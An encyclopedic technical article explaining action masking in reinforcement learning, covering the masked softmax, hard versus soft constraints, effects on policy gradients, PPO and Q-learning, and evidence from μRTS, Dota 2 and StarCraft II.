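# Action masking in reinforcement learning

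## What an action mask is

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. An action mask is a function that marks each action as permitted (1) or excluded (0) in the current situation, before the program chooses. An excluded action has probability zero, however valuable the program estimates it to be. Designers use masks to restrict game-playing programs to legal moves, to stop learners from trying useless actions, and to keep robots and vehicles from taking actions the designers consider dangerous. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes masking as now standard practice in strategy games, combinatorial optimisation and robotics.

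### The terms of reinforcement learning

The program that learns is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a widely used textbook, treat the exchange between them as a sequence of time steps. At each step the agent receives a state, which is a description of its situation, and picks an action. One step later it receives a number, the reward, and a new state. The agent's aim is a large return, meaning the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with later rewards counting for less:

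$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step counts as 8.1.

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. The value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy from then on. An action's value can differ from its immediate reward. For example, braking gives a car no immediate reward but may still be the most valuable action.

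An agent driving a car on a motorway might choose among four actions: keep lane, move left, move right and brake. SMARTS, a driving simulator from Huawei (2022), has a similar mode whose only actions are to keep the lane, slow down, or change lane to the left or right. The state holds the car's lane and speed and the positions and speeds of the vehicles around it. The reward might be small for each stretch of progress and much larger for leaving at the correct exit.

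In most current agents a neural network computes the policy. It takes the state as input and has one output per action. Each output is a logit, an unnormalised score, and an operation called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(z_a(s))}{\sum_b \exp(z_b(s))}$$

where $z_a(s)$ is the logit of action $a$. Learning adjusts the network's weights so that actions with better returns end up with higher scores. But the exponential of any finite number is positive, so softmax on its own never brings an action to probability zero. Training might push a bad action down to one chance in a million. A car that chooses ten times a second makes a million choices in a little over a day of driving.

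### From state-dependent action sets to a mask

In theory, an agent's available actions can differ from state to state. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* writes the available actions as $A(s)$, a set that depends on the state. A footnote adds that a single set for all states is a special case, which Sutton and Barto sometimes assume to simplify notation. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) also calls the fixed set a convenience and notes that, in theory, letting the actions vary only makes the notation more burdensome.

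A neural network has a fixed number of outputs, and graphics processors are fast because they apply one operation to a whole block of states and actions at once. Programmers therefore pool the actions of all states into one set. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives the example of the video game Dota 2, whose pool has 1,837,080 actions. An action drawn from a pool that large is usually unavailable at that moment, such as buying an item without enough gold.

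The mask recovers $A(s)$ from the pool. Let $m(s,a)$ be 1 if the designers' rule permits action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 if it excludes it. The actions marked 1 are the permitted set. The masked policy is what remains when the excluded actions drop out and the others expand to fill the gap:

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{m(s,a)\,\exp(z_a(s))}{\sum_b m(s,b)\,\exp(z_b(s))}$$

Zabounidis and colleagues write it in this form. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) instead multiplies the already computed probabilities by the mask and divides the results by their sum, which gives the same distribution.

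Now suppose the car's exit is coming up on the right. The network has learned to favour moving right when an exit is near, but another vehicle is alongside in the right-hand lane, so the mask excludes that move.

| Action | Logit | Probability without mask | Mask | Probability with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Move left | 0 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.16 |
| Move right | 2 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
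| Brake | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.42 |

The mask preserves the relative probabilities of the permitted actions, so keeping the lane is about 2.7 times as likely as moving left with or without it. The excluded action's logit no longer has any effect. If it rose from 2 to 10, the car would move right more than 999 times in a thousand without the mask, but the probabilities in the last column would not change.

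In code, the usual method is to replace the logits of excluded actions with a huge negative number, such as minus one hundred million, and then apply softmax as before. Huang and Ontañón give an example with four equally scored actions, each with probability 0.25. Masking one of them changes the probabilities to 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. An ordinary computer rounds the exponential of such a number to zero, so this method matches the formula except in a stuck state, where the mask permits no actions. There the formula divides zero by zero and is undefined, but softmax gives every excluded action the same probability because the replaced logits are all equal. The programmer has to handle that case separately.

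Some agents choose by estimated action values and have no softmax to modify. For them the mask is simpler still, since they take the highest-valued action in the permitted set. The Farama Foundation's *Action Masking in the Taxi Environment*, a programming tutorial, shows this with a taxi on a grid that has six actions: four directions, pick up and drop off. At every step the game itself supplies an array of ones and zeros, with a zero for driving into a wall or picking up a passenger who is somewhere else. (The mask also enters the calculation by which an agent learns, for this kind of agent and for the softmax kind.)

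All this assumes that a program can compute $m(s,a)$ with little computation for every action at every step. Reboul and colleagues study problems where it can't. In structural design, for instance, each action refines the current plan, and checking whether a refinement meets the project's constraints may take extensive simulation. So they let the agent choose any action and discover the mask as it goes. The mask in their model affects what happens after the choice. An excluded action earns no reward and sends the agent to a "cemetery" state, where it stays until the episode ends.

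### Three reasons for excluding an action

A zero in the mask can exclude an action for different reasons, and the reason matters. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) lists irrelevant, unavailable and unsafe actions as the ones that masks filter out.

An action is invalid (or unavailable) in a state if the rules or physics of the environment do not allow it there, or if it does nothing. In highway-env, a driving simulator documented in the Farama Foundation's *Actions*, "move right" is invalid when the car is in the rightmost lane, because it has the same effect as "idle". Excluding it saves the agent from wasting a turn but does not make the car safer. Anyone can check the mask by looking up the lane number. Whether an action is invalid or unsafe depends on the environment. On a real motorway, the same turn of the wheel would take the car off the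 carriageway, so the action would be unsafe.

Irrelevant actions are possible and harmless but useless for the task. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It can search, wait or return to recharge. Sutton and Barto leave recharging out of the action set when the battery is high because it "would always be foolish". In their model, waiting also leaves the battery high, and people sometimes bring the robot a can while it waits, whereas recharging never yields one. Excluding an irrelevant action depends on the designer's judgement of its value for the task, and if that judgement is wrong, the robot collects fewer cans.

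When another vehicle is alongside, the simulator's rules and the car's steering still allow a move to the right, and that may well be the quickest way to the exit, but the designers exclude it because they expect a collision. An unsafe action is one that the agent can carry out but that may lead to a state the designers never want to occur. Excluding it therefore requires a prediction about its consequences, which the other two kinds of exclusion do not. Whether the prediction is correct depends on the size and speed of both vehicles and on what the other driver does in the next few seconds, and a mistake may cause a crash.

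One mask often combines these reasons. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) describes a truck whose mask removes lane changes off either side of the road, which requires only a count of the lanes. The mask also removes changes into gaps that are too small. This requires checking the distance to the vehicle ahead in the current lane as the truck leaves it, to the vehicle ahead in the new lane throughout the manoeuvre, and to the vehicle behind in the new lane as the truck enters it, allowing for vehicle dimensions and relative speeds. *Interaction-aware Decision Making with Adaptive Strategies under Merging Scenarios* (2019) uses separate masks for what the vehicle can physically do, for the speed limit and for a safe following distance, then merges them into one. The merged mask doesn't show whether a zero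 comes from a physical limit or a forecast.

The field's terms also blur the distinction. Zabounidis and colleagues call an action valid only if it is both applicable and safe, so opening a door that isn't there and walking into lava are both invalid. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) uses "irrelevant" for actions that are physically impossible, forbidden by a formal specification or evidently counterproductive, although it does sort earlier work by whether the masks were meant to remove useless actions or dangerous ones. Grouping these actions together does little harm if the only goal is faster training, but it is a poor habit in safety work, where the whole case for a mask depends on its predictions.

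A mask also does not indicate which of the actions it permits are good. Many valid actions are bad, as Zabounidis and colleagues point out, and the agent still has to learn from experience which ones.

### Hard and soft constraints

Designers who want the car to stay out of an occupied lane could also leave the action available but discourage it with a penalty or an average cost. This is a soft constraint. Enough expected reward can outweigh a soft constraint, but not a hard one.

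Suppose the designers give the agent a penalty of 5 for moving right when a vehicle is alongside. The other driver usually gives way and the car makes its exit, so without the penalty, moving right has an expected return 6 higher than the best alternative. With the penalty, it is still 1 higher, so an agent that maximises return will move right. The mask sets the probability of moving right to zero, however large the gain in return.

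A penalty of 7 would have been enough here, but to choose it the designers would have had to know in advance the largest gain that any situation might offer. *VAM* (2026), a study of masking in chess, explains that a finite penalty only discourages an action, but as the penalty grows without bound, the optimal policy gives the action zero probability, as a hard mask does. This result applies only to the optimal policy, since an agent still in training has to receive the penalty before it can learn from it.

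Penalties of this size occur in practice. The agent in *Lane Change Decision-making through Deep Reinforcement Learning with Rule-based Constraints* (2019) loses 5 points for trying to change lane off the edge of the road and 3 for changing lane when there is no car in front of it. The car stays in its lane when the agent tries to leave the road, so the attempt gains nothing that could offset the 5-point penalty. The risk that reward will outweigh a penalty is greatest for unsafe actions, because an unsafe action can earn more reward than a safe one.

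A cap on average cost is soft in a slightly different way. Suppose that each collision has a cost of 1 and that the designers cap the expected cost at 0.01 per trip. A policy that crashes on one trip in two hundred is comfortably within the cap. The policy cannot exceed the cap to earn more reward, but within it, the car can take whichever risks earn the most. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes such caps as soft because they tolerate visits to very costly states as long as the visits are rare enough. A hard limit has to hold at every step, but *Safe Score Matching* (2026) notes that even the best policy under an average cap can break the underlying limit on particular trips. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports that methods built for soft constraints do poorly in hard-safety settings, where they either violate the constraints or stay safe by doing very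 little of the task.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends soft constraints for exploration in simulation, for limits that express preferences, and for violations from which a system can recover, such as briefly going too fast. It reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, and warns that they need accurate models and make a system more cautious than necessary. Krasowski and colleagues note that soft methods can work without a model because the agent learns about safety from experience, so it may behave unsafely while it learns.

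A mask is a hard constraint on what the agent chooses, but it strictly constrains what happens to the car only if its ones and zeros are correct, which depends on where they come from.

The taxi game computes its mask from the state that defines the game, so the mask can't be wrong about that state. The truck's gap check relies on a physical model of how vehicles move. The driving agent in *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) relies on sensors, and computes its mask from a point cloud (a set of measured positions in space) of the obstacles detected in the current frame. If the model gets a closing speed wrong, or the sensors miss the vehicle alongside, the mask has a 1 where it should have a 0, and "move right" returns to its old probability of 0.53.

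## How a mask changes the gradient and the value update

A learning agent uses its action probabilities to choose an action and later to learn from the result. If the mask affects only the choice, the agent learns from probabilities it did not act on. The effect of this mistake depends on the learning method. Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities themselves, while Q-learning estimates the value of each action and needs the mask in a different place.

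### The gradient with and without a mask

A policy gradient method lets the agent act for a while, then changes the network's weights so that actions with high returns become more probable. Each action the agent took contributes a change proportional to

$$G\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $G$ for the return that followed the action, and $\nabla_\theta$ for the derivative with respect to each weight. With softmax, the derivative is simple to calculate for the logits. For the action taken it is 1 minus that action's probability, and for any other action it is minus that action's probability.

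Huang and Ontañón illustrate this with four equally scored actions, here called A, B, C and D. The episode ends after one action and the reward is always 1. If the agent samples A without a mask, the gradient for the four logits is [0.75, -0.25, -0.25, -0.25], so A becomes more probable and the others less probable. A mask that excludes C raises the probability of each other action from 0.25 to 0.33, and the gradient after sampling A is then [0.67, -0.33, 0, -0.33].

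The derivative for C is exactly zero because a constant replaces its logit before the softmax, so the network's own output for C doesn't affect any probability. Any constant would have this effect, but only a very low one also brings C's probability to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, a constant about 105 below the largest logit is enough, so minus one hundred million is easily low enough. Minus infinity would also work here, but some later calculations multiply a probability by its logarithm, and zero times minus infinity is undefined, which can spoil the whole update. A finite constant avoids this because the product is then zero.

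### Why the masked update is a true policy gradient

The rule that computes the mask is outside the network, so it isn't obvious that the usual justification for the update still holds. That justification is the policy gradient theorem. It covers any policy whose probabilities are differentiable functions of the weights, and it shows that the update, averaged over experience gathered with that policy, points in the direction in which expected return rises fastest. Huang and Ontañón prove that a masked policy meets the theorem's condition:

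1. In a given state, the mask either leaves a logit as it is (if the action is permitted) or replaces it with a constant (if the action is excluded).
2. Both operations are differentiable. The derivative is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for an excluded one.
3. The logits are differentiable functions of the weights, and so is softmax of the logits. The masked probabilities are therefore differentiable functions of the weights.
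4. The theorem therefore applies to the masked policy, and the masked update is its policy gradient.

The mask can change abruptly from one state to the next without invalidating the gradient, because the derivative is taken with respect to the weights while the state stays fixed. But the mask must depend on the state and not on the weights, or a small change in the weights could turn a 0 into a 1 and make a probability jump. The experience must also come from the masked policy.

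The proof does not show how fast the agent will learn or whether it will act safely. It does not assume that the mask is right, so a mask that excluded the best action and permitted a dangerous one would still produce a true policy gradient, but for a worse policy. The proof also does not cover what happens without the mask. In the example, training does not correct C's logit, so C regains a substantial probability as soon as someone removes the mask.

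A correct gradient doesn't guarantee convergence. *Reinforcement Learning When All Actions are Not Always Available* (2019) derives policy gradient algorithms for environments where the available actions vary at random, as when roadworks close a street, and gives conditions under which these algorithms converge with probability one. Random availability makes the updates noisier, so the paper also develops ways to reduce their variance.

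### Naive masking

A programmer can easily filter the agent's choices without changing the learning code. In this approach, called naive masking, the agent samples from the masked policy, but the program computes the update from the unmasked one.

In the four-action example with C excluded, the agent samples A, B and D equally often. All three earn a return of 1, so none is better than the others and the average update should be zero.

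| | A | B | C (excluded) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive update after sampling A | 0.75 | -0.25 | -0.25 | -0.25 |
| Naive update after sampling B | -0.25 | 0.75 | -0.25 | -0.25 |
| Naive update after sampling D | -0.25 | -0.25 | -0.25 | 0.75 |
| Average naive update | 0.083 | 0.083 | -0.25 | 0.083 |
| Average correct update | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The naive update lowers the probability of C every time because the agent never samples it. A network uses the same weights in many states, so the update can also make C less probable in states where it is valid. Zabounidis and colleagues study this effect in agents trained without masks.

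Here the masked policy stays the same only because the permitted actions have equal logits, which all rise by the same amount. When every return is 1, the average naive update to an action's logit is its masked probability minus its unmasked probability. For the car near its exit, this is about 0.23 for keeping the lane and for braking, but only 0.08 for moving left. The policy would therefore shift toward the first two actions even if all three were equally good.

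The size of the bias depends on how the program scores an action. Most current methods replace the return with an advantage, which is the return minus what the agent expected to get from that state. In the example the agent would expect a return of 1, every advantage would be zero, and both kinds of update would vanish. *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the general relation:

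$$g_{\text{mask}} - g_{\text{naive}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \frac{\hat{A}_t}{I(s_t)} \sum_{a\ \text{excluded}} \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\right]$$

$\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage, and $I(s)$ is the total probability that the unmasked policy gives to permitted actions, which is 0.75 in the example. The formula follows because a permitted action's masked probability is its unmasked probability divided by $I(s)$, so their logarithms differ by $\log I(s)$, which is the same for every permitted action. In the example, the correction for an advantage of 1 is [-0.083, -0.083, 0.25, -0.083], whichever action the agent sampled.

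The paper's conclusion that the naive gradient is valid seems too generous. Its reasoning is that the gradient both raises the masked policy's return and lowers the probability of excluded actions in the unmasked policy. But the second effect is weighted by the advantage divided by $I(s)$, so when an action does worse than expected, the weight is negative and the update makes the excluded actions more probable. If the advantages were exact, they would average zero in each state under the masked policy, so the second effect would cancel out and the naive and masked gradients would be equal on average. The naive gradient is therefore biased to the extent that the advantage estimates are wrong, which they usually are, especially early in training. Many programs, including Huang and Ontañón's, also shift the advantages to average zero over a whole batch, which does not make them average zero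 in each state.

Huang and Ontañón compared the two updates in μRTS, a small real-time strategy game. The agent earned 1 point each time it harvested resources and 1 each time it brought them back to its base. It trained for 500,000 steps on maps of four sizes, with four runs per size. The mask covered only the choices of which unit to command and which unit to attack, so the agent could still make some invalid choices, such as harvesting in a direction with nothing to harvest. The table gives the average return at the end of training and the share of training that agents needed before their average return passed 40.

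| Map | Final return, masked update | Final return, naive update | Training needed, masked update | Training needed, naive update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 8.67% | 11.74% |
| 10×10 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 11.13% | 13.97% |
| 16×16 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 11.47% | 30.59% |
| 24×24 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 18.38% | 49.14% |

Both kinds of agent found their first reward within about 0.1% of training, since both explored under the same mask. The naive agents took longer to learn from it, and the gap was widest on the two largest maps, where the mask excludes far more choices. On the smallest map, though, naive agents earned more because they learned to harvest extra resources on the other side. Naive masking also produced a much higher Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between successive policies. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Huang and Ontañón take the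 higher divergence to mean that the policy changed drastically between updates, and they expect it to cause trouble on harder tasks.

### Stored masks and the PPO ratio

They trained their agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient algorithm. PPO collects a batch of experience and then makes several passes over it, ten in their experiments. After the first few updates, the policy is no longer the one that collected the batch. PPO corrects for this with the ratio $r$ of the action's new probability to its old one, and it maximises

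$$\min\left(r\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\right)$$

where clipping holds $r$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. The usual $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2. The purpose is to stop a single batch from changing the policy too much. Once a good action has become more than 1.2 times as probable, or a bad one less than 0.8 times, it has no further effect on the update.

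In the example, A's masked probability was 0.33 when the agent sampled it. If the program records that number but leaves out the mask when it recomputes the probability for the update, it gets 0.25. The ratio then starts at 0.75, outside the clipping range, although no weight has changed. If A turned out worse than expected, PPO makes no correction, because the ratio makes it look as if A's probability has already fallen far enough. If A turned out better than expected, PPO still makes it more probable, but the update is only three quarters as strong as it should be.

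The mismatch grows with the number of excluded actions. The 24×24 map has 576 squares where the agent could try to select a unit, and usually only two hold a unit it can command. An untrained network with equal logits gives each of these two squares a masked probability of 1/2 and an unmasked probability of 1/576, so the ratio of unmasked to masked probability starts at 1/288.

The remedy is to store the mask with each experience and apply it again in the update, since the program can't always retrieve it once the game has moved on. SB3 Contrib's *Source code for sb3_contrib.ppo_mask.ppo_mask*, part of a popular reinforcement learning library, does this. According to a comment in the code, the ratio of new to old action probabilities "should be one at the first iteration", which people writing their own version can use as a test. RL4LMs, a library for training language models, also keeps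 the mask with each observation.

A mismatch also distorts the KL divergence. Measured from the masked policy to the unmasked one, it is 0.29 in the four-action example and about 5.7 for the unit choice of an untrained agent on the 24×24 map. If Huang and Ontañón's program compared masked old probabilities with unmasked new ones, part of the rise they saw may be this constant gap rather than fast change in the policy. In the other direction the divergence is infinite, because the unmasked policy gives some probability to actions that the masked policy rules out. In a forum post, *Does KL loss make sense when using action masking in PPO?*, a user of the RLlib library reports infinite KL divergence and loss after adding a mask. The user suspected the mask but couldn't tell whether the library computed its updates from masked or unmasked probabilities. This is a single report, and nobody diagnosed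 the cause.

*Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* includes an algorithm that uses the mismatched ratio by design. To produce an agent that doesn't need the mask after training, the algorithm collects experience with the masked policy but optimises the unmasked one. The study compared this off-policy method with the masked update and with naive masking on Huang and Ontañón's game and maps. It trained for a million steps instead of 500,000 and again made four runs.

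| Update | New and old probabilities in the ratio | Typical final return with the mask | Result after removing the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | Both masked | About 34 | Some reward on the smallest map, none on the others |
| Naive | Both unmasked | Almost 40 | About 30 |
| Off-policy | New unmasked, old masked | Almost 40 | Best of the three |

The masked update was the first to pass a return of 40, after 3% to 7% of training, but its returns were unstable afterwards. Naive masking did best on the 24×24 map, with an average of 37.2. The study recommends the off-policy method for most tasks and naive masking for the more complex ones.

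These results conflict with Huang and Ontañón's, whose masked agents ended at 40 on every map. In both studies, however, masked agents passed 40 sooner than the alternatives, after roughly 43,000 to 92,000 steps in the earlier study and 30,000 to 70,000 in the later one. With four runs per setting on a single task, neither study establishes which update gives the best final policy. When the mask will stay on in use, the masked update is easier to justify because it optimises the policy that will run.

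The off-policy method uses importance sampling, which reweights one policy's experience to train another. The paper calls the resulting estimate unbiased, which requires the sampling policy to have some chance of trying every action the other policy might take. A masked policy never tries an excluded action, so the estimate leaves out whatever the unmasked policy would gain or lose by choosing one.

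Developers of language models have run into the same problem. A language model's action is the next token, a word or part of a word, and programs often sample only from the most probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of them, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total, so both mask the vocabulary. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) states that using the mask only during sampling "violates the principles of importance sampling and destabilizes training". The company therefore saves each mask at sampling time and applies it again in training. A mask recomputed after an update could permit different tokens, because it depends on the network's own probabilities, whereas a legal-move mask depends only on the state of the game. The company found that top-p sampling with saved masks kept the model's language consistent during reinforcement learning.

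### Entropy bonuses

To keep the agent exploring, many policy gradient programs add a small bonus for entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability evenly. Huang and Ontañón weight this bonus at 0.01. The program should also compute the entropy from the masked policy.

If the network spreads its probability evenly over all 576 squares except one of the two that the mask permits, the agent selects the same unit every time. The unmasked entropy is still within 0.002 of its maximum of 6.36, so a bonus based on it would barely increase if the agent also tried its other unit. The masked entropy is 0 out of a possible 0.69, so using it for the bonus rewards the agent for trying both units. When the mask permits only one action, the masked entropy is zero whatever the network outputs, and the bonus has no effect in that state.

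SB3 Contrib's *Maskable PPO* documentation describes a function that evaluates past actions using their masks and returns the log probabilities and entropy. The entropy bonus has a weight of zero by default, so users have to turn it on. All three methods in the 2023 comparison used the masked entropy, including the two that computed their ratios from unmasked probabilities.

### Masked Q-learning

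A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of each action in each state. After every step it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. With a mask, the update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a':\,m(s',a')=1} Q(s',a')\right]$$

where $r$ is now the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The mask has to apply both when the agent chooses its action and in the maximum over next actions. The maximum is easy to overlook because the agent may never carry out the action that attains it. (PPO has no such maximum. It learns the value of a state from what happened after the agent passed through it, and the mask has already shaped those events.)

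*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) shows what happens if the mask is applied when the agent chooses an action but not in the value update. Suppose an agent can go north or south. Going south leads to a return of 2. Going north leads to a fork, where an unsafe path has a return of 3 and a safe path has a return of 1. Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over both paths and values north at 3 (leaving discounting aside), so the agent goes north. At the fork, the mask excludes the unsafe path and the agent gets 1. If the mask also applies to the maximum, north is worth 1, so the agent goes south and gets 2. Both agents avoid the unsafe path, but the first gets half the return because its value for north came from an action the mask excludes.

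In this example, the agent learned the correct value of the unsafe path before the mask was applied. If the mask is already on during training, the agent never tries the excluded action in that state, so it has no experience to correct its estimate of that action's value. If the value update then takes the maximum over all actions, including masked ones, it can select an arbitrary value left over from the network's initial weights and pass it back to earlier states.

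Kalweit and colleagues tested the full method on larger versions of the fork, with up to ten tempting but unsafe branches. It needed 25% fewer samples than Q-learning with a penalty when there was one such branch, and up to 90% fewer with ten. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) applies the same principle to states, confining both the agent's behaviour and the update target to a safe set. The paper acknowledges that in some environments it is hard to make sure the agent stays in that set.

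The same mistake can reduce reward when the available actions vary at random. *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) is motivated by online advertising, where an advertisement may become unavailable because its budget has run out. In its example, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.5, or move to a second state for the same reward. From there it can always return for a reward of 0, and sometimes it can instead return by an action called Up, for a reward of 1. An agent that assumes Up is always available will keep going to the second state. If Up is available only 20% of the time, the agent averages 0.35 per step, compared with 0.5 for staying put. Staying is better whenever Up is available less than half the time.

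Boutilier and colleagues correct this by taking the maximum over only the actions that were available in the next state, so the log of past experience has to include those actions. Q-learning therefore needs the mask from the state the agent reached, whereas PPO needs the mask from the state where it acted. Kalweit and colleagues recompute the mask each time they reuse an experience instead of storing it. That works if the recorded state contains everything the mask depends on, which it wouldn't if an advertisement could expire at random.

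Boutilier and colleagues prove that an agent with random masks needs only one set of action values, provided that availability depends only on the current state. An action's value depends on what happens after the agent takes it, not on which other actions were available at that moment. The agent can therefore rank all actions once for each state and take the highest-ranked one available. It doesn't need a separate set of values for every combination of available actions, of which there can be up to 16 for four actions and more than a million for twenty.

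Q-learning can still converge when it takes the maximum over only the permitted actions. Suppose two sets of value estimates differ by at most 10 for any action in any state. Their maxima over the same permitted set also differ by at most 10, and a discount rate of 0.9 reduces this to 9. Each complete round of exact updates therefore cuts the largest error by at least a tenth, for any mask that permits at least one action in every state. *RECREG* (2026) proves convergence for a shield, which limits an agent to actions that meet a safety specification. The estimates converge to the best values attainable under the shield's restrictions if the discount rate is below 1 and the rewards are bounded and never negative.

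A learning agent has to estimate its updates from samples. Boutilier and colleagues prove that their sample-based version still converges with probability one if rewards are bounded, the agent keeps trying every action in every state whenever that action is available, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The proof covers only values stored in a table, though they also used the method successfully with neural networks on commercial advertising and recommendation problems. The permitted set may also change during training. In *RECREG* it depends on a backup policy that is still learning, so the update approaches the one in the proof only as that policy settles.

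"Masked Q-learning" also has a different meaning. Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, split the reward into parts and give each part a weight, which may be zero or negative. They prove that Q-learning with these weights converges. But the weighted parts add up to another reward, and every action stays available, so the theorem provides no evidence about action masks.

One test of the method used Coup, a card game in which players can lie about their cards, with separate rewards for winning, lying successfully, catching other players' lies and provoking false accusations. The agent trained only on the reward for winning. A negative weight on lying, added afterward without further training, cut lies to nearly zero, and the agent won almost as often as before. The weight is a soft constraint, so the agent will still lie if doing so raises its estimated chance of winning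 enough.

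## Masks compared with penalties, with evidence from games

An agent can also learn to avoid invalid actions without a mask. When it tries one, the game ignores the attempt or the designers subtract a penalty from its reward, and the agent should gradually stop choosing invalid actions. But in games with very large action sets, agents trained this way learn slowly or not at all, which is the main reason masks became standard in those games.

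### Masks in Dota 2 and StarCraft II

OpenAI Five, a program that beat a professional team at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, controlled five characters, called heroes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI's paper on the system, describes a pool of 1,837,080 actions. This total is the product of the number of options in four choices. For each action, the agent picks a primary action, such as moving, attacking or casting a particular spell (at most 30 options); a delay of zero to three frames (4); a unit to target (189); and a position on a nine-by-nine grid (81).

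OpenAI wrote simple filters for many of the primary actions, checking, for example, whether a valid target was nearby or a spell was still recharging. The agent chose only among the actions that passed. In two games against the professional team OG, an average of 8.1 primary actions were available at each step. Counting delays, targets and positions, the average was 8,000 to 80,000 available actions depending on the hero, or 0.4% to 4.4% of all possible actions. Despite the filters, the agent could still aim at an invalid target, in which case it did nothing that turn.

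OpenAI also used a mask in the learning update. A movement order has no target unit, so the game ignores whichever unit the network selects. Learning from that selection would have added only noise to the gradient, so the mask excluded it from the update.

DeepMind took a similar approach to StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build an army and try to destroy the opponent's buildings. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) describes a research version of the game with about 300 basic functions. Most functions need further details, such as a point on the screen, which brings the number of possible actions to about 100 million. At each step the game lists the functions currently available. For instance, a player can move a unit only after selecting it. The agents masked the unavailable functions and renormalised the probabilities of the rest, but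 they did not mask the details. Even with this masking, none of the agents learned to win a full game against the easiest built-in opponent.

Two years later, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of ranked human players. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) puts the number of possible choices at each step at about 10<sup>26</sup>. *Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021) lists invalid action masking as one of three kinds of human knowledge that AlphaStar used. The other two came from recordings of human games, and AlphaStar learned to imitate 971,000 of these before it began reinforcement learning. DeepMind tested the system with various components removed or changed, but the published tests don't include one without the mask, so AlphaStar's success is weak evidence for masking in particular.

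StarCraft researchers still use masks of this kind. In *Two-Bridge* (2026), a benchmark built on the game, the agent can move only while it has living units and attack only while enemies are present.

### Penalties and masks in μRTS

Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties on the same harvesting task and four maps they used to test naive masking. The agent can usually command only two units, a base and a worker, so a randomly chosen square holds one of them with probability 0.125 on the smallest map (2 of 16 squares) and about 0.0035 on the largest (2 of 576).

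The masked agents are those from the comparison with naive masking. The other agents had no mask and lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid action. Each setting again had four runs of 500,000 steps, with at most 200 steps per episode. The table gives the average return over the last ten episodes, apparently excluding the penalties.

| Map | Mask | No penalty | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 1 |
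|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.0 | 30.25 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 0 |
| 10×10 | 40.0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 16×16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 24×24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Unmasked agents matched the masked ones only on the smallest map with a penalty of 0.01. They took 14.3% of training to pass a return of 40, compared with 8.7% for masked agents. The averages of 30 and 30.25 on that map are consistent with three successful runs and one failure. On the other maps, no unmasked group averaged more than 1, the reward for harvesting a single load.

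Unmasked agents also took longer to find a reward at all. Masked agents found their first within 250 to 400 steps, while the others needed between 2,000 and about 17,000. (The slowest group, at 3.43% of training, had a penalty of 1 on the 10×10 map. The paper's text gives this figure for a penalty of 0.01, but its table gives 1.57% for that setting.)

This delay can't be the whole explanation, because even the slowest group still had more than 96% of its training left. Without a penalty, agents on the largest map picked a square with no unit about 198 times in a 200-step episode. With a penalty, agents in all but one setting learned to avoid this mistake almost entirely, but on the three larger maps they still didn't learn to do the task and harvested next to nothing.

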